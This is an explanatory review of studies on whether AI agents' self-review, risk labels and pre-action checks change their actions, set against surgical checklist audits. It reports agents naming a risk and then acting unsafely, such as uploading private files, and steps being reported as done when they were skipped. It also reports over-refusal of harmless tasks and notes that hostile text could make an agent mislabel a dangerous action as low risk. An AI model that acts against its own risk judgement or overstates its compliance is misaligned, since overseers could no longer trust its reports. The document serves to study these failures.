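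A model that reviews its own work in the same conversation still has its earlier reasoning in context, which may lead it to defend that work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts in Korean, each with five planted errors, under several conditions. Software then matched its findings to the planted errors. The score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched one.

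A review in a fresh session, given only the finished text, scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in that session. The fresh session's lead over the second same-session review is unlikely to be chance, but its lead over the single review could easily be chance.

The first version of the paper claimed a clear advantage over both. Song then found that 92% of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded that run because it might not contain real model output. The fresh-session reviews were also in English while the same-session reviews were in Korean, which complicates the comparison. The evidence for using a fresh session is therefore modest, and even in a fresh session the reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors.

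Review by a different model might help more if models are lenient towards their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images, without telling the reviewing models which model had written each answer. It reports that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, beyond any general leniency. The same-model reviewer in Tanveer's study rejected too much instead, so the direction of the bias may depend on the task or the prompt.

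*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 30 texts and added reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, not reliably better than Claude's 28.6% in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24.0%, or 27.0% when it saw the text without the original request. A second model's review is therefore not automatically better than a model's review of its own work.

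The stronger argument for using a second model is that it finds different errors, but much of the measured benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two by Claude found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of 145 errors where the pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also used Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, while its other two runs found 37 and 29.

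As a reviewer, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (40.7% against 37.2%) but lower on documents (24.5% against 42.1%). Song did not test these differences for significance. The matching software counted real faults as false alarms if nobody had planted them, so all these scores may be too low. Both experiments ended with the list of findings, so they did not test whether an agent would have acted on them.

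### Spending the same tokens on more attempts

A review uses extra computation, which can often improve a model's results however it is used. The simplest alternative is to have the model answer the question several times and take the most common answer. In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared this kind of majority vote with a debate between copies of GPT-3.5. With nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% on school maths problems and the majority vote scored 88.2%.

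Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, extended the comparison to seven methods, using three small Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from each of two maths sets. Mirzaei counted every token that a method generated and compared its accuracy with that of a majority vote costing the same. These are the results for the largest model on the harder set:

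| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 66.7% | 543 |
| Three rounds of self-criticism and rewriting | 66.7% | 2,627 |
| Majority vote at the same cost | 73.0% | 2,627 |

No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten comparisons the method did reliably worse than the vote, and in all ten the model inspected its own output. Only two of these ten results remain significant under a stricter correction for the number of comparisons.

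Mirzaei found that in five of the six combinations of model and problem set, three rounds of criticism and rewriting gave exactly the same accuracy as a single attempt and used about five to six times as many tokens. The most likely explanation is that the rewriting changed few answers. However, Mirzaei does not report how many answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and equal numbers of each would also leave accuracy unchanged.

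Reflexion failed more plainly. In this version, the model judged its own answer and tried again only if it thought the answer was wrong. The smallest model judged all 300 of its answers correct, although about a quarter were wrong on the easier set and more than half on the harder one. It never tried again, so the self-assessment had no effect on its answers. The method therefore used little more compute than a single attempt, and it compared well with a vote that used the same amount. Someone who looked only at the scores might have credited this result to the reflection.

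Another test had the model write eight solutions, then compared its own choice of the best one with a majority vote over the same eight. The smallest model's choice scored 8 to 11 points below the vote. For the largest model, the gap was only 1 to 2 points and could be chance. Even the largest model is very small by current standards, so the study cannot show whether frontier models would also do worse than a vote, and the shrinking gap is a reason not to assume they would.

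A limit on answer length also favoured voting on the harder set. It cut off some solutions before they reached an answer. A method with one final solution could then fail the question, while voting could still use the attempts that finished. On questions where every method produced a readable answer, the largest model's self-criticism scored 4.5 points below voting instead of 6.3, and the difference was no longer significant.

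A review can be less effective than voting with the same number of tokens and still improve on having no review, so that comparison alone does not show that the review is empty. Voting also needs answers that software can compare, so it suits a refund decision better than a written report. If the refund agent never opens the order record, ten attempts may all miss the earlier refund, whereas a review that includes opening the record could find it.

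### When removing the review made the result worse

Reviews have done better in some systems that give the reviewer something to check against. *An Evidence-Grounded Multi-Agent System for High-Level Bio-Robot Design* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs living cells to act as simple machines, such as cells that sense a tumour and record that they reached it. The system searches a library of biological parts and proposes a design in a report. Before the system finishes, three review agents check whether the parts fit together, whether they behave as required, and whether a record or paper supports each claim.

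The researchers ran the system on 50 requests with and without these agents. They counted "false gaps", where the report states that no suitable part exists although the search had found one. Removing the review raised these from 3 to 10. Another language model also scored the quality of each report from 0 to 10. Without the review, the average score fell by 0.78, and 38 of the 50 reports scored lower.

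The false-gap figure probably overstates the effect. Chen and colleagues reran the complete system for several removal tests, and it produced 3 to 7 false gaps per run. In the test that removed the review agents, the complete system happened to produce 3, the lowest count. The drop in quality is more convincing, because if the review made no difference, at least 38 of the 50 scores would be lower by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The paper does not say whether the version was hidden from the scoring model.

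In one case without the review, the system had already found a part but labelled it "external, not retrieved" and then claimed that the library had no such part. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the report with the search results, without solving the design problem again. The software also discarded any finding that did not cite an existing part or piece of evidence, and a repair stage could revise the affected part of the design. The reviewers therefore had outside information and a way to change the result. Programming agents that test their repairs also have both, and removing the testing step from GPT-5 mini's plan also made its results clearly worse.

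## Comparisons of stated risk with the action taken

Some agents have to rate the risk of each action they propose. Software may use the rating to decide whether to hold the action until a person approves it, or it may only store the rating. If the rating is only stored, it can affect the result only by influencing what the model does.

### How OpenHands uses the label

OpenHands, an open-source framework for building programming agents, has the acting model label its own actions as low, medium, high or unknown risk. The process has five steps:

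1. The software adds a required field called "security_risk" to the description of every tool that can do more than read.
2. The model fills in this field when it writes a tool call, alongside details such as the command to run.
3. The software copies the label into the log entry for the action.
4. A component called the security analyzer looks up the label.
5. A confirmation policy decides whether the action runs or waits for a person.

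The developer chooses the policy, and the label affects the decision under only one of the three.

| Policy | Low or medium risk | High risk | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never confirm | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Confirm risky actions (default settings) | Runs | Waits | Waits |
| Always confirm | Waits | Waits | Waits |

OpenHands' developer guide *Security & Action Confirmation* says that adding an analyzer does not by itself change when the agent asks for approval. Two agents can therefore log the same risk labels even if only one of them ever stops because of a label. When an action waits for approval, the user can approve or reject it. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) explains that the agent may try a safer alternative after a rejection.

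The guide also describes the analyzer as a separate model, which conflicts with the process above. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, confirms that the agent rates the risk of its own actions. Since the label is part of the tool call, the model has probably chosen the action by the time it writes the label. In that case, a label that the software only records cannot affect that action, though it may influence later ones.

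An enforced label has a different weakness, because the software responds to the label and not to the actual danger. In the guide's demonstration, a user asks the agent to print "hello world" and mark this harmless action as high risk so that the approval prompt appears. Hostile text in a web page or file could presumably make the agent label a dangerous action as low risk. For this reason, OpenHands also offers analyzers that use fixed rules to find dangerous commands, such as mass deletion. Developers can combine these analyzers with the model's label, in which case the highest rating applies.

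### Knowing a risk, recognising it and avoiding it

How much an enforced label can prevent depends on how well the model recognises risks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured this separately from what models know about risk in general and from what they do. They ran agents on tasks with simulated tools, kept 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky, and made three tests from each run:

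- **Knowledge:** The model read a short description, such as an agent deleting files to free disk space without checking whether they mattered. It then answered whether the action was risky.
- **Recognition:** The model read the full record of the run and answered the same question.
- **Action:** The model took over the run just before the risky action. It passed only if another model judged that what it did next carried no risk at all.

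| Model | Knowledge | Recognition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

The first two columns are hard to interpret because all 328 cases were risky. A model that answered "yes" every time would score 100% on both tests. The third column probably exaggerates how often agents take risks, since every case came from a run that had already gone wrong. In the original collection of 934 runs, the judging model found a risky action in 524, or 56%.

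Each model judged the risk in one session and acted in another, where it did not have to label anything. The low pass rates in the action test suggest that models often fail to use judgements they can make, which is a reason to ask for the judgement before the action. Because the sessions were separate, the pass rates do not show agents defying their own labels.

In Tang and colleagues' remedy, a separate call to the same model checks each proposed action. If it finds a risk, it returns a criticism and the agent proposes again. Another call first summarises the run for the checker, because models had done better on short descriptions than on full records. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the action test rose from 14.0% to 69.3%. The share of failed tests therefore fell from 86% to 31%, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. The 55.3% reduction in risky actions reported in the paper's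 abstract is actually the difference in percentage points.

Every model also scored higher for helpfulness with the checker than without it. But the test contained no safe actions, so it didn't measure how often the checker would delay harmless work. The checker and the judging model used similar criteria, including whether the agent had asked the user's permission, which may have made the checker look somewhat better than it is.

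### Four levels of awareness

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, studied awareness and action within the same response. They stopped recorded runs at a decisive point and had 20 models write the next thought and action. A panel of three models then judged whether the action was safe and assigned the thought to one of four levels.

| Level | What the thought contains | Refund agent |
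|---|---|---|
| D0 | No sign of the risk | Treats the request as routine |
| D1 | The risky fact, mentioned without concern | Lists the earlier refund as part of the order history |
| D2 | The fact as a reason for concern | Notes that the earlier refund may rule out another |
| D3 | The likely consequence as well | Adds that the shop would pay twice |

The most informative scenarios are the 624 in which doing exactly what the user asked would cause the harm, such as emailing someone the private key to a cryptocurrency account. In the table, D2 and D3 count as recognising the risk. The last two columns are calculated from the shares that Shang and colleagues report.

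| Model | Recognised the risk | Unsafe when it recognised the risk | Unsafe when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 13% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77% | 22% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75% | 17% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 17% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 56% | 88% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39% | 42% | 87% |

The four strongest models acted safely in about 80% or more of the cases where they recognised the risk. Llama 3.3 70B acted unsafely in more than half of those cases. Merely mentioning the risky fact (D1) did not help. Between 75% and 95% of actions at that level were unsafe, which for several models was as bad as D0 or worse. An auditor who searches a log for any mention of an earlier refund would therefore count many thoughts that accompany unsafe payments.

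The link between awareness and safety comes partly from how the scale is defined. A thought reaches D2 if it treats the risk as a reason for concern or for holding back, so a thought from a model that has already decided to stop will usually qualify. The link may also arise because obvious risks are easier both to name and to avoid. The awareness ratings are rough, since the judges' majority agreed with human graders on 68% of the thoughts in a validation sample, compared with 79% of the safety judgements.

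One scenario shows how a change in the request can alter the label. A user asked the agent to check a customer list for sensitive data and then share it with a marketing agency. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited privacy law and asked for confirmation. In another version, the user approved sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and was then unavailable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still mentioned privacy law but shared the list. Seven other models that had been concerned about the file in the first version treated it as ordinary contact details in the second and shared it. The file was the same in both versions, although the user had arguably authorised sharing it in the second. Software that relied on the models' labels would probably have allowed most of these actions without asking anyone.

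### Whether labelling reduces harm

In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), GPT-4.1 noted that uploading sensitive files to a public folder would breach privacy, then started the upload. A model's stated judgement and its action may have partly separate causes inside the model. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations can control its stated safety judgement without a corresponding effect on its action.

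Cases like this cannot show whether labelling reduces harm overall. Suppose an agent that writes no labels causes harm in 40 of 100 risky cases. When it has to label the risk first, it causes harm in 20, and it names the risk in 15 of those. An auditor who compares labels with actions will find 15 contradictions, even though labelling has halved the harm. The auditor would find no contradictions for a second agent that labels every action low risk and causes harm in 40 cases with or without the labels. To tell these agents apart, the auditor also needs to run them without the labelling step.

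Tang and colleagues nearly make this comparison. Besides the checker, they tested a prompt that told the agent to use its written thoughts to identify risks before each action. The average pass rate rose from 14.0% to 45.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 15.6% to 69.2%. However, the same prompt told agents not to take risky actions without the user's permission. That rule alone could have produced much of the gain, and finding out would require testing it without the risk assessment.

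Shang and colleagues tested the effect of the written thought by giving four models 150 scenarios with and without the instruction to write one. Without the instruction, the share of unsafe actions rose from 17.3% to 22.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 42.0% to 52.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 19.4% to 20.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The thoughts may therefore have made some models safer. But they were general reasoning about what to do next, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of assessing risk.

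### Asking just before the action

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) provides a more direct comparison, using agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the water temperature as 40 °C, and another records that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself. Each task also has a harmless version, which in this case has water at 32 °C.

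The researchers replayed runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash up to the page where the next click would confirm the booking, then split each run into two branches. In one the agent continued as usual, and in the other it first had to answer whether the action should go ahead. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5.3 percentage points without extended reasoning and by 11.5 points with it. Both reductions are unlikely to be due to chance, and the question lowered completion of the matching harmless tasks by less than 3 points. In the main experiment, the same model had carried out the harm in 78% of runs without reasoning and 52% with it, so most of the problem remained.

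The question often failed because the agent did not recognise the danger when asked. When the fact about the person was on the site where the agent was making the booking, the agent said to stop in 29–45% of harmful tasks, and harmful confirmations fell by 17–27 points. When it had read the fact earlier in an email, it said to stop in only 2–14%. Models used the same facts much more easily when the researchers showed them all the relevant pages together in a separate session. With reasoning, they then said to stop in 90–97% of harmful tasks and 9–15% of harmless ones.

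Without reasoning, the figures were 62–73% and 38–44%. A test with only risky cases, like the one by Tang and colleagues, would not have shown how often these models also objected to harmless bookings.

A general instruction at the start of the run, telling the agent to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting, had a larger effect than the question at the end. This one sentence lowered the harmful share by about 22 percentage points, both with and without reasoning. It may have worked better because it applied while the relevant pages were still in view. It did not require a written label, so looking for risks can help an agent even if it does not record a rating.

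Some stronger models take few harmful actions, so a risk label can prevent little. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful actions in the main experiment, though it completed only 78% of the harmless twins. Adding a risk label to such an agent could delay legitimate work more than it prevents harm.

### Naming security risks before writing code

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet on 186 tasks, each asking for a new feature in an existing program. They compared the agent's work with and without a step in which it identified likely security weaknesses. In one condition, it received a general reminder about security. In another, it first chose the relevant weaknesses from a list and then wrote the code with them in mind. In a third, they told it the correct weakness.

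| Condition | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 | 84 |
| Agent names the risks first | 93 | 27 | 66 |
| Agent receives the correct risk | 103 | 28 | 75 |

The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages. Naming the risks led to 18 fewer working but insecure solutions, though the overall fall in working solutions accounts for 13 of those. The gain of five secure solutions could easily be chance. The step seems to have changed what the agent wrote, so it was not obviously empty, but much of the change was for the worse.

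The agent also labeled weaknesses imprecisely. It named about seven per task, although the average task had 1.1, and still often missed the right one. But better labels might not have helped much. Even when the researchers supplied the correct weakness, only 28 of the 103 working solutions were secure.

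## Empty compliance in human organisations

Hospitals, building firms and public bodies required people to plan, assess risks and check their work long before anyone required this of AI agents. The surgical safety checklist is an especially useful case because researchers have compared patients' outcomes before and after hospitals adopted it, and have watched what surgical teams do while a colleague ticks the boxes.

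The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its surgical safety checklist in 2008. The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud at three points: the sign-in before anaesthesia, the time-out just before the first incision, and the sign-out before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are factual checks, such as the patient's identity and allergies. Others require team members to share information, such as their names and roles, or how much blood loss the surgeon expects.

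### The same checklist with different results

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the checklist. Each hospital had a local investigator to lead the project and a full-time data collector. The researchers also told each investigator where the hospital's safety practice fell short. Deaths fell by nearly half and major complications by more than a third. Complications fell at all eight hospitals, though at five the fall could have been due to chance.

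A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each introduced a checklist. Neither deaths nor complications fell by more than chance could explain.

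| | Eight hospitals (2009 study) | Ontario (2014 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Same-day surgery | About 10% | About 61% |
| Compliance | Six key measures all taken for 34.2% of patients before, 56.7% after | Checklist reportedly used in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

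The compliance figures measure different things. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether each patient received six specific measures, such as antibiotics within the hour before incision. Even with the checklist in use, more than four in ten patients did not receive all six. In Ontario, each hospital reported the share of its operations in which staff had used a checklist. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether an operation counted. The Ontario figure does not measure how many items a team went through with any care.

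### Why Ontario saw so little change

The checklist may still have had a small effect in Ontario. The estimated odds of death were 9% lower after its introduction, with a 95% interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the refund agent, detecting a halving of Ontario's death rate takes about 6,600 operations in each period, but detecting a fall from 0.71% to 0.65% takes about 295,000. Urbach and colleagues had just over 100,000 in each period, so they could rule out an effect as large as the one in 2009, but not a small one. If the fall was real, it amounts to about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

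Most of Ontario's patients also faced little risk. About 61% went home the same day, and a fifth had eye surgery, so there were few deaths to prevent. But results were not much better for the higher-risk patients who were admitted to hospital. Their starting risk was slightly higher than in the 2009 study, yet their death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, a relative fall of about 8%. Low risk can explain why the absolute numbers were small, but not why the relative fall was so much smaller than in the 2009 study.

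Weak study designs may explain part of the difference. Neither study had a control group, so anything else that changed at the same time could have created or hidden an effect. Staff in the 2009 study knew their hospital was taking part, which may have made them more careful, although the results held after the researchers allowed for whether a data collector was in the room. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals are more likely to publish an improvement than a failure. In their own data, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more, so the checklist would have looked very effective if only the six had published their results.

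The Ontario data also have problems. Administrative records can miss complications, and the odds of a complication in same-day surgery appeared to more than double after hospitals introduced the checklist. The checklist is unlikely to have caused this, so chance or a change in recording may have distorted the figures. The healthcare publisher Longwoods ran a reply from critics of the study's methods and conclusions, at least two of whom appear to have been co-authors of the 2009 study.

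Finally, Ontario's hospitals may have implemented the checklist poorly. Nearly all of them ran some educational programme, but the province required no formal team training. The Hospitalist doubted the hospitals' figures in the headline of *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014), which includes remarks from an editorial by the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape. Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues (2014) later interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists. They report in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* that teams went through the checklist inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it was not.

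A Dutch hospital study that Urbach and colleagues discuss seems to support this explanation. Staff completed the checklist in full for only 39% of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77% lower for patients with a completed checklist, but no lower for patients whose checklist was partly complete or blank. Urbach and colleagues point out that much of this difference probably has another cause. A team rushing a bleeding patient into surgery may skip the checklist, and such a patient is more likely to die anyway. Correlations between an agent's compliance and its success have the same weakness.

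Supporters of any procedure can say after a disappointing result that nobody carried it out properly. To test that claim, someone has to watch.

### What observers saw

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared completed checklists with video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. Teams had completed 89% of the items according to the ticks, but 47% according to the recordings.

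An audit that checked only whether teams held the sign-in and time-out would have found perfect compliance, because every team held both and every record correctly showed them. It would have missed the items that teams skipped within those stages. The sign-out took place in 36 operations but was recorded in 93%, or about 42, so at least six sign-outs were recorded that did not happen, which is equivalent to an agent skipping a step and reporting it as done.

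The true gap may be smaller than 42 points, because the researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. An anaesthetist's silent check of the patient's airway would not have counted. But the checklist exists partly to make staff share such information with the rest of the team. The usual gap may also be larger, because the staff had agreed to be recorded and may have done better than usual as a result.

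Other audits found gaps of very different sizes. *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (Giles, Munn and colleagues, 2017) reports what trained observers saw in 11 hospitals. Teams confirmed the patient in 99% of cases and the procedure in 97%, but the instrument counts in only 56%. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) reviews video of the time-out in 212 operations on blood vessels in Belgium. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes an audit by Salgado (2016) that used sound recordings at a US hospital. The largest gap is in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021), which compares patients' notes with direct observation at one Australian hospital.

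| Audit | According to the records | According to observers or recordings | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 100% | 3.5% | 96.5 |
| Giles and colleagues | 86% | 27% | 59 |
| Rennie and colleagues | 95.5% | 46.8% | 48.7 |
| Møller and colleagues | 89% | 47% | 42 |
| Salgado | 97.6% | 73.6% | 24 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some audits measured the share of checklist items completed and others measured whether a team carried out the whole checklist correctly. In every case, though, recorded compliance was higher than actual compliance.

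Watching a team also cannot show whether the checklist would stop a mistake. *Timeout procedure in paediatric surgery* (Muensterer et al., 2021) tested this by having a surgeon deliberately read out something false during the time-out, such as the wrong name or the wrong side of the body. The team spoke up in 54% of 120 operations. This is a rare measurement of how often people catch an error, and it shows that the check had some effect but was unreliable. *Surgical safety checklist* (Tartaglia and Matos, 2022) cites the study as evidence that poor implementation reduces a checklist's benefits. Some of the teams that missed the error had presumably gone through the items aloud, so an observer scoring their compliance would have given them full marks.

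### The source of the 96.5-point gap

*The Compliance Gap*, Shin's study of whether agents follow instructions about how to do a task, uses surgery for comparison. Its abstract mentions "96.5pp gaps in surgical-checklist audits" without naming a source. The figure almost certainly comes from a paper by Brown and colleagues, which is in Shin's reference list and reports two percentages that differ by exactly 96.5 points.

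The plural "gaps" is misleading because, according to a summary of Brown and colleagues' work, this was one audit at one hospital in Adelaide. The audit began a project to fix a problem there. The other audits in the table found gaps less than two-thirds as large.

The 3.5% figure may also make the staff look more negligent than they were. If it is the share of operations in which the team did everything correctly, a few omissions per operation are enough to produce it. A team that performs each of 19 items 84% of the time, independently of the others, will complete all 19 in 0.84¹⁹ ≈ 3.6% of operations.

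Shin compares the 96.5 points with a gap of roughly 47% between what people intend and what they do, and concludes that models, which approach 100%, need their own measurement system. These figures cannot be ranked against each other because one concerns people's private intentions, another a hospital's paperwork, and the last a task in which agents read files in a batch. The human figures also come from ordinary life and work, while Shin designed the agents' task to test for the problem.

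Shin also credits the improvement in the 2009 study to making each spoken confirmation observable, but the study gives little support for that. A data collector directly observed the operation for only 37.5% of patients, and the improvement remained significant after the researchers adjusted for whether one was present. The programme also combined the checklist with training, feedback on weaknesses and local leadership, so the study cannot show how much each part contributed. Shin's description implies that all 7,688 patients had the checklist, but 3,733 of them had surgery before it was introduced.

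### Later evidence in favour of checklists

When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomised trial had shown that the checklist worked. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) soon reported one from two Norwegian hospitals, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five groups of surgical teams started using the checklist one after another, in random order, and the researchers compared operations with and without it. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. The random order makes it less likely that the most enthusiastic departments started first, but with only five groups, some other change during the trial could still have affected the result.

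In *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-Based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues studied a voluntary programme that helped hospitals in South Carolina introduce the checklist. At the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. At the other hospitals, it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may be better at improving in general, but the two groups' death rates had followed similar trends before it began.

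Given these studies, the checklist can probably prevent harm when teams use it properly, but the audits show that a hospital's own records are poor evidence of proper use. Brown and colleagues raised observed compliance from 3.5% to 63% with a laminated form, staff education, coaching and changes that staff had suggested.

### Why organisations keep steps that may do nothing

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the procedures improve the work. In one of their examples, a company that employs econometricians can show investors and customers that it plans rationally, even if nobody reads the analyses. If a project fails, its managers can point to the careful process behind the decision. Following every formal rule might get in the way of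 the work, so organisations let the work differ from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Organisations also avoid inspecting the work too closely. On this account, an empty step may last for years because it serves a purpose other than its official one.

The accounting scholar Michael Power applied a similar idea to inspection itself in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot examine the work directly, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it, which produces documents. The audit then becomes partly a ritual that reassures people. Ontario's public reporting fits this description. The Ottawa Hospital's web page *Surgical Safety Checklist* still gives the number of times staff completed the checklist, as the province requires of every hospital that performs surgery. The page tells patients that the hospital counts its use of the checklist, but not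 whether anyone listened during the time-out.

*Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026), a commentary on the Belgian study, points out that the person who reports compliance often belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report a high figure. Still, a ritual can have real effects. Ontario's reporting requirement seems to have been good at getting hospitals to adopt a checklist, whether or not it improved how they used it. Of the province's 101 hospitals, 37 began using one in April 2010, three months before the requirement took effect.

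Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not do what the procedure requires. In means–ends decoupling, they do it, but it has little to do with the result it is supposed to produce. The distinction matters at the hospital that Brown and colleagues described, where records showed full compliance but observers saw almost none. The project then closed much of this gap between policy and practice. Staff felt that the new process made patients safer, but the project mainly measured compliance, which cannot by itself show whether patients came to less harm.

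For agents, the first kind corresponds to a skipped step and the second to an empty one. Bromley and Powell expected the first to become harder to sustain as outsiders demand more evidence, and the second to become more common. The same could happen with agents if companies respond to overclaiming by auditing tool logs. Agents would then perform more of the required steps, and a larger share of the remaining failures would be steps performed without effect. This prediction rests only on analogy, and nobody has tested it.

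Drew Rae and David Provan made a related distinction in *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019). Safety work is whatever an organisation does in the name of safety, such as meetings, forms and audits. The safety of work is how well the organisation protects people from harm at work. They argue that much safety work serves to reassure the organisation and show others that it is committed to safety, and that the link between safety work and actual safety is often weak or unknown.

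One example is the "Take 5" card, which many construction workers fill in before a task to record its hazards. *Should We Cut the Cards?* (2022), by Jop Havinga, Mohammed Ibrahim Shire and Rae, studied a large construction project that alternated between requiring the cards, making them optional and banning them. From interviews and observation, they found no evidence that the cards improved planning, made workers more attentive or helped managers deal with hazards. The cards did leave a record that might protect people from blame. Accidents are too rare for the study to have measured a small effect on them, but it comes close to a removal test on a written risk assessment. Its result resembles the case of the refund agent, whose risk labels never stop a payment.

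### How far the comparison with agents goes

The most useful similarity is that what people or software can record is easier to reward than what is effective. Shin connects this with an economic theory by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) about workers who divide their effort between tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. In a simple version, a nurse spends time r on the record and time s on the checks themselves, and chooses the amounts that maximise

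b × r + v(s) − c(r + s)

Here b is the reward for each minute spent on the record, v(s) is the value that the nurse personally places on the checks, and c is the cost of the total time. At the best division, an extra minute is worth the same on either task:

v′(s) = b

The value of an extra minute of checking, v′(s), normally falls as the nurse does more of it. If the hospital raises b, the reward for complete records, the nurse therefore spends less time on the checks. This can make care worse, even though the nurse cares about patients.

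Shin uses the theory to explain why AI agents nearly always recorded reasons for their decisions but rarely masked personal data in the required order. The agents' behaviour does resemble what the theory describes, but the formula assumes someone who dislikes effort and values the checks for their own sake. Nobody has shown that a language model does either. Training that rewards only text could produce the same pattern in a model that does neither.

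People's motives are also more varied, and sometimes visible. Surgical teams are short of time, and the typical time-out in Copenhagen covered eight items in about 40 seconds. Rank matters too, as more experienced surgeons in the Belgian study were less likely to start the time-out or to complete it. As far as anyone knows, an agent has no career to protect and no colleagues to impress, so the desire for legitimacy is a poor explanation of why it would write an empty review.

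That desire can explain a good deal about the company that deploys the agent. A shop may keep a review step in its refund agent because customers, insurers or regulators like to see one, and it may have little reason to find out whether the step works. Meyer and Rowan's theory and Power's both apply to this decision directly, not by analogy, because the company is an organisation like those they wrote about. If a regulator asks for evidence that the agent's plans are logged, the shop can fully comply even if the plans have no effect on payments.

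Habit is another point on which the comparison is only suggestive. Turley and Brindle describe the worry that repeated use can turn a checklist into box-ticking. A model with fixed weights is the same at its thousandth refund request as at its first, if each starts in a fresh session. Within one long run, earlier text can change how the model behaves, and a series of reviews that all end in approval might make another approval more likely. A tester could check for this effect by deleting the earlier reviews from the context, which is not possible with a surgeon's memory of past checklists.

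The greatest practical difference between human organisations and AI agents is how easily researchers can test a step. A surgeon cannot operate on the same patient twice, once with the checklist and once without. Even after a study of more than 200,000 operations in Ontario, people disagreed about whether the checklist, the hospitals or the study had failed. A tester can replay an agent's run without the step, while holding constant factors that changed alongside the checklist in hospitals, such as training and researchers' attention. Evidence that a human procedure was empty is therefore a reason to test an agent's version of it, but a poor substitute for the test.

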